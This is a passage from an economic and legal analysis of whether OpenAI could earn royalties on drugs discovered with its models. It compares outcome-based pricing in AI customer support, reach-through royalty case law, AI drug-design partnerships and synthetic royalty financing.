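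AI has sped up the early work on Insilico's drug, but not the later stages. The phase 3 trial will involve 320 patients. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, so the drug will have taken almost eleven years if everything goes to plan. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company's fastest programs take 9 to 18 months to produce a candidate, and that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". ProMarket, an economics publication, compares Insilico's figure of about eighteen months with four to six years for the same early work done traditionally, a substantial saving of three or four years.

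AI can't shorten the 52 weeks that each patient in Insilico's trial spends taking the drug or a placebo. Insilico expected to start the trial around the end of August 2026 and to enroll the last patient in November 2028. It expects results in December 2029 and plans to apply for approval the following March. AI might, however, shorten the more than two years of recruiting, for example by finding suitable patients in hospital records, and the three months between results and application.

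Albergotti accepted that AI could help run trials but expected only marginal gains. That may be too dismissive. If AI halved the recruiting time, rentosertib could reach the market more than a year sooner. A patent's term runs from the date of filing, which usually comes before human trials, so a year saved in trials can add nearly a year of sales before competitors may copy the drug. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, that would be nearly $1 billion in extra sales.

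But the evidence for gains on this scale is thin. Most of what drug companies have reported concerns paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects their claims. Pfizer reports producing the first draft of a trial report 40% faster, and Merck reports cutting the work on a fully human-reviewed draft from 180 hours to 80, with half the errors. No outsider has replicated any of these savings, which are also small compared with the length of a trial. Certara, which sells software for this work, puts the average time from a trial's final data to an approved report at 83 days, so even an instant report would take less than three months off rentosertib's eleven years.

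Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* goes further than Albergotti. Once a drug is in trials, its developer can change the dose, the patients and the trial design, but not the molecule, so the essay argues that AI companies will have little to offer. This probably understates how much those three choices matter. A drug that fails in a broad group of patients can work well in a narrower one, and an AI that identified the right group could rescue it.

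But even very useful help with trials would be a poor basis for a royalty. A program that recruits patients can do so for any company's drug, and it plays no part in inventing one. It can fairly be compared to King's word processor, and the natural price is a fee per trial or per patient.

Albergotti's point about sparse data fits the OpenAI Foundation's reasons for its data grants. Mahajan and Trefethen say that drugs often fail because researchers can't predict how the body will absorb and distribute them. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will build open datasets to help predict this. Another goes to CTD Commons, which will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs so that other researchers can learn from failures that companies usually keep private.

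If these projects work, AI will get better at predicting which drugs will fail, and the quality of candidates should rise. But the data will be open to everyone, including OpenAI's competitors. Private data would not help OpenAI much more, because most of it belongs to the drug companies, which could use it to improve their own models.

### Rival and open-weight models

Some drug makers already use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. BioPharma Dive's *Why today's leading drug developers are fine-tuning open models* (2026) describes two that matter for drug discovery. OpenFold3 predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them, and Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind. Five of the twenty largest drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, trained OpenFold3 further on more than 20,000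 structures from their own research, without showing one another the data. The resulting model beat every public model in their tests. The article is an advertisement by Nebius, which rents out the computing power such projects need, but the companies' work on OpenFold3 is publicly documented.

These models don't replace everything OpenAI sells. OpenFold3 can't read a thousand papers on fibrosis and suggest a target, or plan the next month of experiments. A drug maker needs a general model for that work, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic, Google and the makers of open-weight models to supply one. In a 2025 review, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage from any fixed level of ability.

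Falling prices weaken OpenAI's position further. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At 13-fold, a search that costs $2 million today would cost about $154,000 in a year and $12,000 in two. At 5-fold, it would cost $80,000 in two years. A customer who can expect such a drop will not easily agree to pay for the same search with a share of ten or fifteen years of sales.

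Those tests don't measure drug discovery, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact. A multiple-choice chemistry question has a known answer, while checking a proposed drug takes years of laboratory work and trials. The price of a good molecule may therefore be falling much more slowly than the price of a correct answer. Customers may also spend what they save on bigger searches with newer models, so their bills might not fall.

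The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to companies like OpenAI than they seem, because the leading laboratories' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good reason to expect OpenAI to keep its customers, but they stay because its prices are low, so it doesn't suggest that they would pay a royalty.

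OpenAI would have its best chance of getting a royalty just after it reached an ability that no one else had. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at that point, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra, until competition pushes the price down. A royalty contract could keep the income from that advantage coming for longer, because the percentage would stay the same after rivals caught up.

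A drug company might be right to sign a royalty deal. Suppose rivals will match OpenAI's new model in a year, and the company values money 10% less for each year it has to wait. Waiting for a rival model would reduce the value of any drug it finds by about 10%. A 1% royalty on sales would take 4% of the profit from a drug that earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. If the company is certain that only OpenAI's model can find the drug now, the royalty is the better choice. Otherwise, signing makes sense only if the company thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the new model will save it the year.

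Before the research begins, when neither side knows what the model will find, OpenAI would have to persuade the drug maker that its AI is worth a royalty. It would probably need results from real drug programs to do so, and the best of those results, such as zasocitinib's, came from other companies' software.

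## Paying only when the AI finishes the task

At the end of August 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had given some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation, which is far simpler than finding a drug. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of it, and OpenAI declined to comment. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* adds that OpenAI had not announced the offer, and that the customers, prices and terms were unknown. The most important unknown term is what OpenAI counts as a completed conversation.

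Friar confirmed part of the story about a week later. Hu reports in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* that she told a Goldman Sachs conference OpenAI was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes. She also said life sciences was one of the industries OpenAI was concentrating on. Hu reports no link between the two remarks, and customer support is still the only task anyone has named.

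### What counts as a finished task

Customer support suits this kind of pricing because a seller can usually tell whether its AI resolved a question, though sellers judge this differently. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer says nothing for 24 hours, and that Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back. Its competitor Zendesk waits 72 hours and has a second AI model check each conversation before it bills. TNW puts Zendesk's price at roughly $1.20 to $1.50 for customers that commit to a volume.

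Someone who stops replying may have gotten an answer or given up in frustration. Rike and Buchanan point out that the seller defines what counts as a finished task, so a loose definition increases its revenue until customers dispute their invoices. Zendesk's check reduces this problem, but it costs money to run, and the model doing the checking can also make mistakes.

Taylor, OpenAI's chair, is also chief executive of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. Sierra says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that it agrees with the customer beforehand on the criteria for each outcome. It usually charges nothing if the agent leaves the problem unresolved or passes it to a person. Sierra may charge per conversation instead when pricing by outcome doesn't suit the work, such as when an agent only greets callers and directs them to the right department.

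So when Taylor forecast in July that companies would focus more on outcome-based pricing within twelve months, he was also forecasting demand for what Sierra sells. Chang reports that he told CNBC businesses would soon stop watching token costs closely because outside providers were taking over that job. *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024) reports that he promised in February 2024 to step aside at OpenAI whenever the two companies' interests might overlap. OpenAI's support contracts look like such a case. He can stay out of OpenAI's decisions about them and still have a business interest in what he forecasts publicly.

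Rike and Buchanan cite a survey that gives him some support. The investment firm ICONIQ found that 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. Buyers are less keen. The research firm Futurum found in May that 43% preferred to pay for use and 27% for outcomes, according to TNW. Decagon, which also sells support agents, says the vast majority of its customers choose to pay per conversation rather than per resolution. Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* responded to Friar's January post by saying that outcome-based pricing appeals more to sellers than to customers.

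One reason may be that customers with easy questions save money by paying per conversation. Suppose a seller spends $0.40 on each conversation and offers a choice of $0.50 per conversation or $0.99 per resolution. A customer whose questions the AI resolves 80% of the time would pay an average of $0.79 per conversation on the per-resolution plan, so it chooses to pay per conversation. A customer whose questions the AI resolves only 30% of the time would pay about $0.30 per conversation on the per-resolution plan, so it chooses that plan, and the seller loses about $0.10 per conversation. If a seller offers both plans, the customers with the hardest questions can end up on the one where the seller bears the cost of failure.

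### Friar's measure of value

In July, Friar proposed that businesses judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar". Customers can use this measure to assess what they get while still paying OpenAI by the token. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), she tells companies to calculate the cost per successful task by dividing the full cost of a kind of work, including employees' time, human review and repeated attempts, by the number of tasks that met the required standard. Each company still has to decide what a successful task is worth.

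Her point is that a model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per conversation and resolves 20% of them, while another costs $0.30 and resolves 90%. The AI bill per resolution is $0.50 with the cheaper model and $0.33 with the more expensive one. If an employee then handles each failure at a cost of $5, the average conversation costs $4.10 with the cheaper model and $0.80 with the other.

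OpenAI benefits if customers do this calculation, because its models are among the most expensive, as Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* notes. But the calculation can also favor a competitor. If both models resolved 90% of some simple kind of question, the $0.10 model would be the better choice for it. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them and save the leading models for the hardest work.

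### The break-even price

A seller that charges only for successes breaks even if it charges c/q for each one, where c is the cost of an attempt and q is its chance of success. This is because 1,000 attempts cost 1,000 × c and produce about 1,000 × q successes. For example, if an attempt costs $1 and works half the time, the seller has to charge $2 per success to break even.

Rike and Buchanan give an example in which an AI handles 10,000 conversations a month, each costing the seller $0.10, for a total of $1,000. If the AI resolves 40% of them, each resolution costs the seller $0.25. If it resolves 25%, each costs $0.40. At a price of $0.99 per resolution, that drop reduces the seller's monthly gross profit from $2,960 to $1,475. Under usage-based pricing, the customer would bear that loss.

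Rike and Buchanan write that Intercom at first charged $0.99 for a resolution that it expected to cost $1.21, a loss of $0.22 each time. Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, has said that the company "actually took a hit on each resolution at the start". Rike and Buchanan trace his account of the launch to an October 2025 interview, *The Customer Service Revolution*, on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that Intercom had recently sponsored. The $1.21 figure is less certain than the loss and is best treated as an estimate from the time of the launch, because McCabe's quoted remark contains no figure and, as Rike and Buchanan say, Intercom has never published its cost per resolution.

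Customers on Intercom's forum were discussing an even higher price in May 2023. In the thread *Thoughts on Fin pricing* (2023), one objected to paying $1.90 per resolution and said a human agent would cost no more. Another understood the price to be "at cost" but wanted to pay 25 to 50 cents. McCabe has since put the full cost of a human resolution at $26. If the first customer and McCabe are both right about their own businesses, the most a customer would pay for the same result varies more than tenfold.

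Intercom's staff explain in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that in early 2023 users hesitated to pay for something that might not work. Charging per resolution let users check what Fin had done before they paid, which gave Intercom a reason to accept the early losses.

Fin then got much better. Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said it resolved about 35% of conversations at launch and later about 65%. The newsletter GTMnow puts the starting figure at about 27%, and Kyle Poyar, who writes about software pricing, puts it at about 25%. If a resolution cost $1.21 at the start, each conversation cost between $0.30 and $0.42, depending on the starting rate. With that cost unchanged, Intercom would have broken even once Fin resolved between 31% and 43% of conversations. At 65%, a resolution would cost between $0.47 and $0.65, which would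 leave a comfortable profit at the $0.99 price. McCabe says Fin now earns margins like those of ordinary software, but the company has not published them.

Reid credited only a couple of points of the improvement to better underlying models, and most of it apparently came from Intercom's work on the product around them. Intercom also cut its costs by replacing an OpenAI model that cost $250,000 a month to summarize conversations with an open-weight model it had trained further for the job. OpenAI can make a support contract profitable by improving its models, but it may also have to do much of the kind of work Intercom did, or rely on its customer to do it.

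Predictions of the future cost of AI customer service differ widely. In March, Taylor said that falling model costs would push the price of a customer-service call toward one cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). Rike and Buchanan report that the research firm Gartner expects a resolution by generative AI to cost more than $3 by 2030. A drug royalty would have to last for decades, whereas a seller of support can adapt to this uncertainty by changing its prices within months. HubSpot, for example, switched in April from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation.

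### Proving what the AI contributed

A fee per resolution depends only on whether the AI did the job. The seller gets the same $0.99 whether its AI resets a password or keeps a customer who was about to cancel a $100,000 contract. It bears the cost of failures but earns nothing extra when a success is especially valuable. So OpenAI's support contracts, as The Information describes them, do not yet share value in the way Friar described at Davos.

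Salesforce wants to go further, and offers custom contracts that tie the price of its AI agents to extra sales or savings. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has described a future in which a customer pays $2 because Salesforce made it $20 or even $40, 机器之心 reports. To charge that share of 5% to 10%, Salesforce has to show that it caused the gain. 机器之心 gives the example of a company whose sales rise 20% in the three months after it starts using AI. The AI may have helped, but so may a new product, a marketing campaign or the time of year. In *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing*, Verdantix expects the problem to get harder as one piece of work passes through more companies' systems.

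In customer support or sales, the two sides can settle the question with an experiment. They randomly assign half of the customers to the AI and half to the usual staff, then compare the results. With thousands of customers, chance differences between the groups mostly cancel out.

A drug company can't rerun the discovery of a drug without the AI. It could randomly assign research programs to teams with and without OpenAI's models, but it would need far too many programs. Suppose the models raised the share of candidates that win approval from 12% to 20%, as in the previous section's hypothetical. The company would need about 325 candidates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and it would have to wait a decade for the results.

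Even a perfect record of how scientists found the drug might not settle what share each contributor deserves. For example, an OpenAI model might suggest the target, OpenFold3 might predict its shape, and a chemist might find the change that makes the molecule safe. If the drug would not exist without all three contributions, each could be credited with 100% of its sales, for a total of 300%. The parties would have to negotiate the shares, and the result would depend on how easily the drug company could have replaced each contributor.

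A contract can avoid the argument by setting a rule in advance, such as a 1% royalty on any molecule that OpenAI's model proposed and the company took into trials. But this gives the company a reason to change the molecule slightly, or to use another supplier's model for the last step. A broader rule, covering any drug from a program that used the model, would be harder to evade, but the company would also owe royalties on drugs to which the model contributed almost nothing.

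### From support queries to drugs

The table compares the result that OpenAI reportedly charges for with the one on which a royalty would depend.

| | Resolved support query | Approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Time to result | Days, including the wait to see whether the customer returns | Roughly 10 to 15 years from finding the target |
| Number of results | Thousands a month | Perhaps one from ten candidates that enter trials |
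| Control of the rest of the work | The AI handles the whole conversation, using the customer's information and rules | The drug company runs the trials and sales, and regulators decide on approval |
| Proof of the AI's part | A transcript in which no employee took part | Records of the model's suggestions, amid years of other people's work |
| What the seller gets | A fixed fee for each success, and the cost of failures | A share of sales, and the cost of failures if the royalty replaces usage charges |

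The number of results matters as much as the delay. An AI that handles 10,000 separate conversations a month and resolves 40% on average will resolve between about 3,900 and 4,100 in 95% of months, so the seller can set a price close to c/q and be fairly sure of covering its costs. With ten drug candidates that each have a 10% chance of approval, there is a 35% chance that none succeeds. OpenAI would need royalties on 29 such candidates to bring that chance below 5%. The formula also omits the delay, and for a seller that values money 10% less for each year it waits, a twelve-year wait roughly triples the break-even price.

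OpenAI would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. Intercom could see within days whether a change to Fin had helped. If OpenAI misjudged its models' chance of finding a good drug, it might keep signing royalty contracts for ten years before trial results showed the error. Those results would also depend on which doses and patients its partners chose.

Paying on completion could work for the early stages of drug research, where results come sooner and in larger numbers. A drug company might pay for each new molecule that binds to its target strongly enough in a laboratory test. If OpenAI spends $50 on each proposed molecule and 2% pass, it would need to charge $2,500 per passing molecule to break even. The companies would have to agree on the test and who runs it, since a drug company that did its own testing could save money by underreporting passes. OpenAI would also profit from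 molecules that pass the test but make poor drugs. A stricter test that also covered safety in cells would reduce this problem but cost more.

Friar's measure also works well here, because laboratory tests can cost far more than the AI. Say a model costs $1 per molecule, each test costs $1,000, and one molecule in a hundred passes. The drug company then spends $100,100 for each molecule that passes. A better model that cost $100 per molecule but doubled the pass rate would cut this to $55,000, so the company should be happy to pay a hundred times as much per molecule for it. That is a good reason for OpenAI to charge more for a model that finds better molecules, but it can do so through usage charges or a fee per success, without any claim on the drug's sales.

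If OpenAI let drug companies choose between usage charges and a royalty, it would face the same problem as a support company with two plans. A company confident in its program would pay for usage and keep all its sales revenue, while one with doubts would choose the royalty, so that it owed nothing if the drug failed. Altman's version might avoid this, because OpenAI, as an investor, could turn down weak projects. But it would have to recognize them, and the drug company will usually know more about its own program.

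## How suppliers and funders have won royalties on other companies' drugs

Drug companies have promised a share of sales to outsiders who provided a patented research method, a molecule they had designed, or money to develop a drug. OpenAI has something in common with each kind of outsider, since it owns a research tool, customers can use the tool to design molecules, and Altman spoke of OpenAI as an investor. But the outsiders could usually bargain with something OpenAI doesn't have, such as a patent on the method or a molecule that nobody else could sell.

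### Royalties for the owner of a research tool

A reach-through royalty is one that the owner of a research tool takes on products discovered with the tool, even though the products do not contain it. A microscope maker would collect one if it took 1% of the sales of every drug found with its microscopes. OpenAI would also collect one under the arrangement Friar described on the podcast.

Housey Pharmaceuticals won royalties on other companies' drugs with patents on a way of testing molecules. A scientist adds the same molecule to two lines of cells, one of which makes more of a chosen protein than the other. If the two lines respond differently, the molecule probably acts on that protein. According to the federal district court in Delaware's decision in *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2002), Housey licensed the method to more than 30 companies. Eli Lilly and the biotechnology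 company Scios agreed to pay royalties on drugs they discovered with it. Takeda instead paid a lump sum based on its research budget. Housey offered both arrangements to Bayer, which refused them and asked the court to declare the patents invalid.

At least one very large drug company has accepted a reach-through royalty for a general research method. Housey could insist on payment because its patents covered the method, and a company that used the method in the United States without a license risked a lawsuit. OpenAI can refuse access to its own models, but it can't stop a drug company from using Anthropic's.

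Reach-through royalties were already unpopular by then. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, had asked a working group why scientists were struggling to get one another's tools. The *Report of the National Institutes of Health Working Group on Research Tools* (1998) counted databases and software as research tools. The group found that several major universities routinely asked companies for reach-through royalties, and that drug companies put up considerable resistance.

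One of the companies' objections was that royalties add up. Suppose a drug earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and its discovery involved ten tools. The drug would still be very profitable if one tool's owner took 2% of sales, but if all ten owners did, they would take 20 of the 25 cents. Each owner may think 2% is modest, and the working group noticed that tool developers tend to overvalue their own tool because they forget how many others the research needs.

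Universities had their own complaints about companies' tools. One told the group it seemed unreasonable for a company that had only lent a material to get greater rights in the resulting inventions than the sponsor that had paid for the whole project. Negotiations also took time. The University of Pennsylvania reviewed 425 agreements for transferring research materials in one year, up from 197 the year before.

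The working group found that the dispute was fiercest over tools that help with many research problems and don't end up in the product. OpenAI's general models are an extreme example. But the report also contains a good argument for Altman's proposal, which is that a high upfront price can put a broad tool out of reach of universities and small companies, while a reach-through royalty lets them pay later, and only if they discover something valuable. The group thought some biotechnology companies might prefer this, perhaps hoping to pass the royalty on to a larger company that took over the drug. The larger company would presumably offer less for the drug as a result, so the biotechnology company would still bear much of the cost.

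NIH rejected that argument. In guidelines for the institutions it funds, NIH (1999) wrote that when a company uses a tool only for its own research, royalties on a final product that doesn't embody the tool "discourage use of tools and are not appropriate". It suggested a signing or annual fee instead. One commenter pointed out that reach-through terms can help researchers get materials cheaply at the start. NIH replied that the practice also multiplied the competing claims that were making materials hard to get, and told institutions to accept such terms only rarely and under close control.

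NIH still calls reach-through royalties inappropriate in its guidance. The policy directly binds only recipients of NIH money, so OpenAI and Lilly could agree on any royalty they liked. But a university laboratory with an NIH grant would go against NIH's expectations if it promised OpenAI a share of future drug sales in exchange for free computing. The Bayh-Dole Act, which governs inventions made with federal money, also bars the laboratory from promising OpenAI ownership of the resulting inventions.

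### What a tool's patent can and cannot reach

Housey also tried to use its patents against Bayer's drugs directly. Under US law, importing or selling a product "made by" a patented process is infringement, even if the process took place abroad. Housey argued that this rule covered both the drugs Bayer had identified with the method and the information the method produced.

In *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2003), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, rejected both claims. It read "made" as "manufactured". Information isn't manufactured, and identifying a molecule isn't a step in manufacturing it. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2003) explained, the owner of such a patent can't stop a competitor from using the method overseas and bringing the results into the United States. Wiggin and Dana, another law firm, noted that the Patent Office was also opposing patent claims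 that covered every compound a test might identify but didn't describe the compounds.

A patent on a method of finding drugs with AI would therefore give OpenAI no automatic claim on a drug that someone found with it. The customer would have to promise to pay, and the Delaware court had already decided that a tool's owner may ask for such a promise. Bayer had accused Housey of patent misuse, which means using a patent to gain more than it covers. According to the law firm Klarquist's summary, the Supreme Court had held in *Zenith Radio* (1969) that a patent owner may not insist on a percentage of all of a licensee's sales, including sales of products that don't infringe.

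The Delaware court found that Housey hadn't insisted on royalties from drug sales. It had offered two kinds of license and kept negotiating for years, and Bayer gave no evidence that it had proposed its own terms. The court held that two companies may use drug sales to measure a tool's value if both find that convenient. If OpenAI ever based a royalty on patents, it would be safer offering the customer ordinary usage-based pricing as an alternative.

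A patent also limits how long a royalty can last. In *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), the buyers of a patented machine had agreed to pay annual royalties even after its last patent expired. The Supreme Court ruled that a patent owner can't charge royalties for use after expiry. It kept the rule in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), a case about a Spider-Man toy. According to Justia, Marvel's corporate predecessor had bought Kimble's patent for a lump sum and 3% of future sales, with no end date. Marvel later discovered *Brulotte* and asked the courts to confirm that it could stop paying when the patent expired, and they did.

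This would be a serious problem for a drug royalty that depended on a patent covering OpenAI's method. A US patent typically expires 20 years after the application, so one that OpenAI applied for in 2026 would expire in 2046. If a customer used the method in 2030 to find a drug that reached the market in 2042, OpenAI could collect royalties for only four years.

Companies have several ways around the rule. Willamette Law Online's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015) notes that the parties can still postpone payment by other arrangements. The Supreme Court's examples include paying after a patent expires for using it before expiry, and charging for trade secrets as well as patents. The law firm Freshfields describes contracts that lower the royalty rate once the patents expire and treat the remaining royalty as payment for know-how.

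A more recent case suggests that reach-through royalties may be largely exempt from the rule. Dyax searched for antibodies on behalf of Ares, a subsidiary of the German drug company Merck KGaA. It used phage display, in which viruses carry many antibody fragments on their surfaces so that scientists can pick out those that stick to a target. Ares used the results to develop a cancer drug, Bavencio, and agreed to pay royalties on its sales. Ropes & Gray (2024) report that the payments run until 2027, long after the last of an important group of licensed patents expired. Ares argued that under *Brulotte* it no longer had to pay.

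The trial court disagreed. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the court saw the royalties as delayed payment for Dyax's research and a way for the two companies to share risk and reward. In August 2024, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for Dyax, but for a different reason. It reasoned that Ares didn't need to use the expired patents to sell Bavencio, so a royalty on Bavencio's sales wasn't a charge for using them.

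The same reasoning would help OpenAI, because a drug company doesn't use an AI model when it sells pills. But Ares had signed a contract, and Dyax had done research for Ares as well as licensing the patents.

### Companies that design the molecule

Royalties are common when the outside company helps to invent the drug. The table gives terms that the companies announced.

| Designer and drug company | Upfront | Possible milestone payments | Royalty on sales |
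|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs and Eli Lilly, January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| Recursion with Roche and Genentech, December 2021 | $150 million | More than $300 million per program, for up to 40 programs | Tiered |
| Exscientia, now part of Recursion, and Sanofi, January 2022 | $100 million | Up to $5.2 billion | High single digits to mid-teens |
| Schrödinger and Novartis, November 2024 | $150 million | Up to about $2.3 billion | Mid-single to low double digits |

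A milestone is a payment due when a program reaches an agreed point, such as the start of a trial or a level of sales. Companies like to announce the maximum they could receive, but most programs fail, and only the upfront payment is certain. Excluding royalties, the upfront payment is about 3% of the maximum in the Isomorphic deal, 2% in Exscientia's and 6% in Schrödinger's. Even so, these companies have won royalty rates several times the 1% used in earlier examples, as well as the upfront payments.

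Drug-design companies such as Isomorphic do much more than supply a model. Isomorphic, which Alphabet founded in 2021, has its own chemists and a private set of models called IsoDDE. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that IsoDDE estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make and test. Lilly chose Isomorphic to find molecules for particular targets. A company that subscribes to a general model has to find them itself.

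Recursion mainly contributes laboratory data. It switches off genes in human cells or treats the cells with molecules, photographs the cells, and uses AI to find similar changes. If switching off a gene changes cells in the same way as adding a molecule, the gene and the molecule may affect the same biological process. Roche and Genentech hadn't done these experiments themselves, and they have paid Recursion $30 million at a time for the resulting maps, years before any drug could reach the market.

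Schrödinger is the best comparison for OpenAI because it sells similar technology in two ways. Most of its customers license the software for a fee, run it themselves and owe nothing on the drugs they find. In collaborations like the one with Novartis, Schrödinger's own scientists work on the molecules, and it can earn milestone payments and royalties. In 2024 it took in about $180 million from software and $27 million from drug discovery. The software helped to produce zasocitinib, so drug companies know how good it is, but most still pay only a fee to use it.

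Schrödinger made money from zasocitinib by owning part of Nimbus, the company that developed the drug, which Schrödinger had helped to found. When Takeda bought the drug, Schrödinger's share of the proceeds came to about $147 million in 2023, nearly as much as its software revenue that year. Owning shares in a customer avoids many of the difficulties of a royalty. The shareholder doesn't have to prove what its software contributed, and it gets paid when the company sells the drug, which can be years before patients start buying it. But Nimbus was one success among many projects, and Schrödinger had supplied its expertise as well as its software.

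OpenAI could become this kind of partner for selected projects. It would need chemists, biologists and laboratories, or another company that had them. It might also have to promise not to help a competitor with the same target, which would be awkward because it sells its models to the whole industry.

### Keeping the drug

A company that is good enough at designing drugs can develop its own instead of taking royalties on other companies' drugs. Isomorphic Labs is doing this alongside its partnerships. On 17 November, it announced that it had raised $5 billion in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with Alphabet also investing (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company will spend part of the money on clinical development. It reported positive results from laboratory and animal research, both in its own cancer and immunology programs and with partners, but it hasn't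 yet begun a human trial.

Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion series C was its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, calls the two rounds the largest in biotechnology this year and notes that Isomorphic raised the latest one while technology stocks were falling. Together with an earlier $600 million, the two rounds bring the company's total to $7.7 billion.

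A drug's owner earns far more than a royalty holder if the drug succeeds. On $1 billion of annual sales with a 25% profit margin, the owner earns $250 million a year. A designer with a 5% royalty would get $50 million, and a tool owner with 1% would get $10 million. But the owner pays for trials, including those of drugs that fail. Schrödinger decided in 2025 to stop taking new drugs into trials on its own and look for partners instead, a few months after the deaths in its trial of SGR-2921.

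Isomorphic's fundraising weakens the case that expensive AI-driven research needs OpenAI's money, at least for companies with a record as strong as Isomorphic's. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, and few biotechnology companies could raise a tenth as much. Alphabet also separates its AI sales from its drug business. Google sells its general Gemini models to drug companies by usage, while Isomorphic owns drugs and signs royalty deals, so a drug company can use Gemini without wondering whether Google will want part of its next product.

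### Investors who buy a share of sales

Altman compared OpenAI to an investor, and investors already pay for a share of drug sales. The AstraZeneca deal described earlier involved an existing royalty. In a synthetic royalty, the drug's developer creates a new royalty by selling an investor a share of the drug's future sales for money now. Gibson Dunn's *Royalty Finance in Life Sciences* (2026) counts 133 royalty deals of all kinds from 2020 to 2025, worth more than $32 billion.

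Covington's *Fourth Annual Synthetic Royalty and Drug Development Financing Study* (2026) gives the terms of 67 deals worth at least $25 million each that public biotechnology companies signed from 2019 to 2025. The table compares those terms with Altman's offer.

| | Deals in Covington's study | Altman's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the drug | In human trials at the earliest, and usually past them | Before anyone has found the molecule |
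| What the investor provides | Cash, with a median of $60 million upfront and $125 million in total | Some or all of the cost of running OpenAI's models |
| Starting royalty | 1% to 17%, with a median of 7% | No rate given |
| Limit on the investor's return | In 72% of deals | None mentioned |
| Claim on the drug's patents or other assets if the company doesn't pay | In 82% of deals | None mentioned, and no drug exists yet to secure it |

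The limit on returns makes a 7% royalty less expensive than it looks. Suppose an investor provides $125 million for 7% of sales, and the royalty ends once the investor has received twice its money, the median limit for drugs that have finished trials. If the drug sells $500 million a year, the investor collects $35 million a year and reaches the limit after about seven years, and the developer then keeps all the revenue. Neither Friar nor Altman mentioned such a limit, and a drug company would probably ask for one.

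OpenAI could hardly accept the usual limit, because it would be investing so early. For drugs still in trials, Covington found a median limit of 4.25 times the investment. If an investor reaches that limit whenever a drug succeeds and loses everything when one fails, it needs at least a 24% chance of success to break even. A candidate entering trials has roughly a 10% chance of approval, so the investor would need about ten times its money back on each success, plus compensation for the wait. The highest limit in the study was 11.14 times. OpenAI would be funding the search before a candidate existed, when the odds are even worse.

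Investors have been moving further away from such risks. Covington reports that all the deals in 2025 involved drugs that had finished phase 3 or been approved, though the largest seems to be an exception. In that deal, Royalty Pharma agreed to pay Revolution Medicines up to $1.25 billion, with $250 million at the start, and the pancreatic cancer drug involved was still in phase 3. But Revolution already had good results from earlier trials, and Royalty Pharma could hold back much of the money until it saw more.

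So Altman would be offering something the royalty market mostly doesn't provide. Small companies looking for a first molecule usually raise money by selling shares to venture capital firms. A company that can't find enough investors, or doesn't want to give up more shares, might welcome OpenAI's help. If other investors had declined, OpenAI would have to ask why.

### Compute instead of cash

Computing, unlike cash, can also be worth different amounts to the two sides. A drug company can spend cash on chemists, animal studies or trials, but it can use OpenAI's computing only to run OpenAI's models. If OpenAI spends $20 million to supply computing with a list price of $50 million, a contract that lets it collect twice the list price could bring in $100 million, five times what it spent. The drug company should therefore base its negotiation on what another supplier would charge for the same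 work, which may be well below $50 million.

Falling token prices make this harder. A promise of a fixed number of tokens would favor OpenAI, because later tokens would cost it much less to supply. A promise of a fixed dollar amount of computing, priced at the time of use, would favor the drug company. OpenAI would have an advantage over an investor who pays everything upfront, because it could provide the computing gradually and stop if early results were poor, much as Royalty Pharma can hold back later payments.

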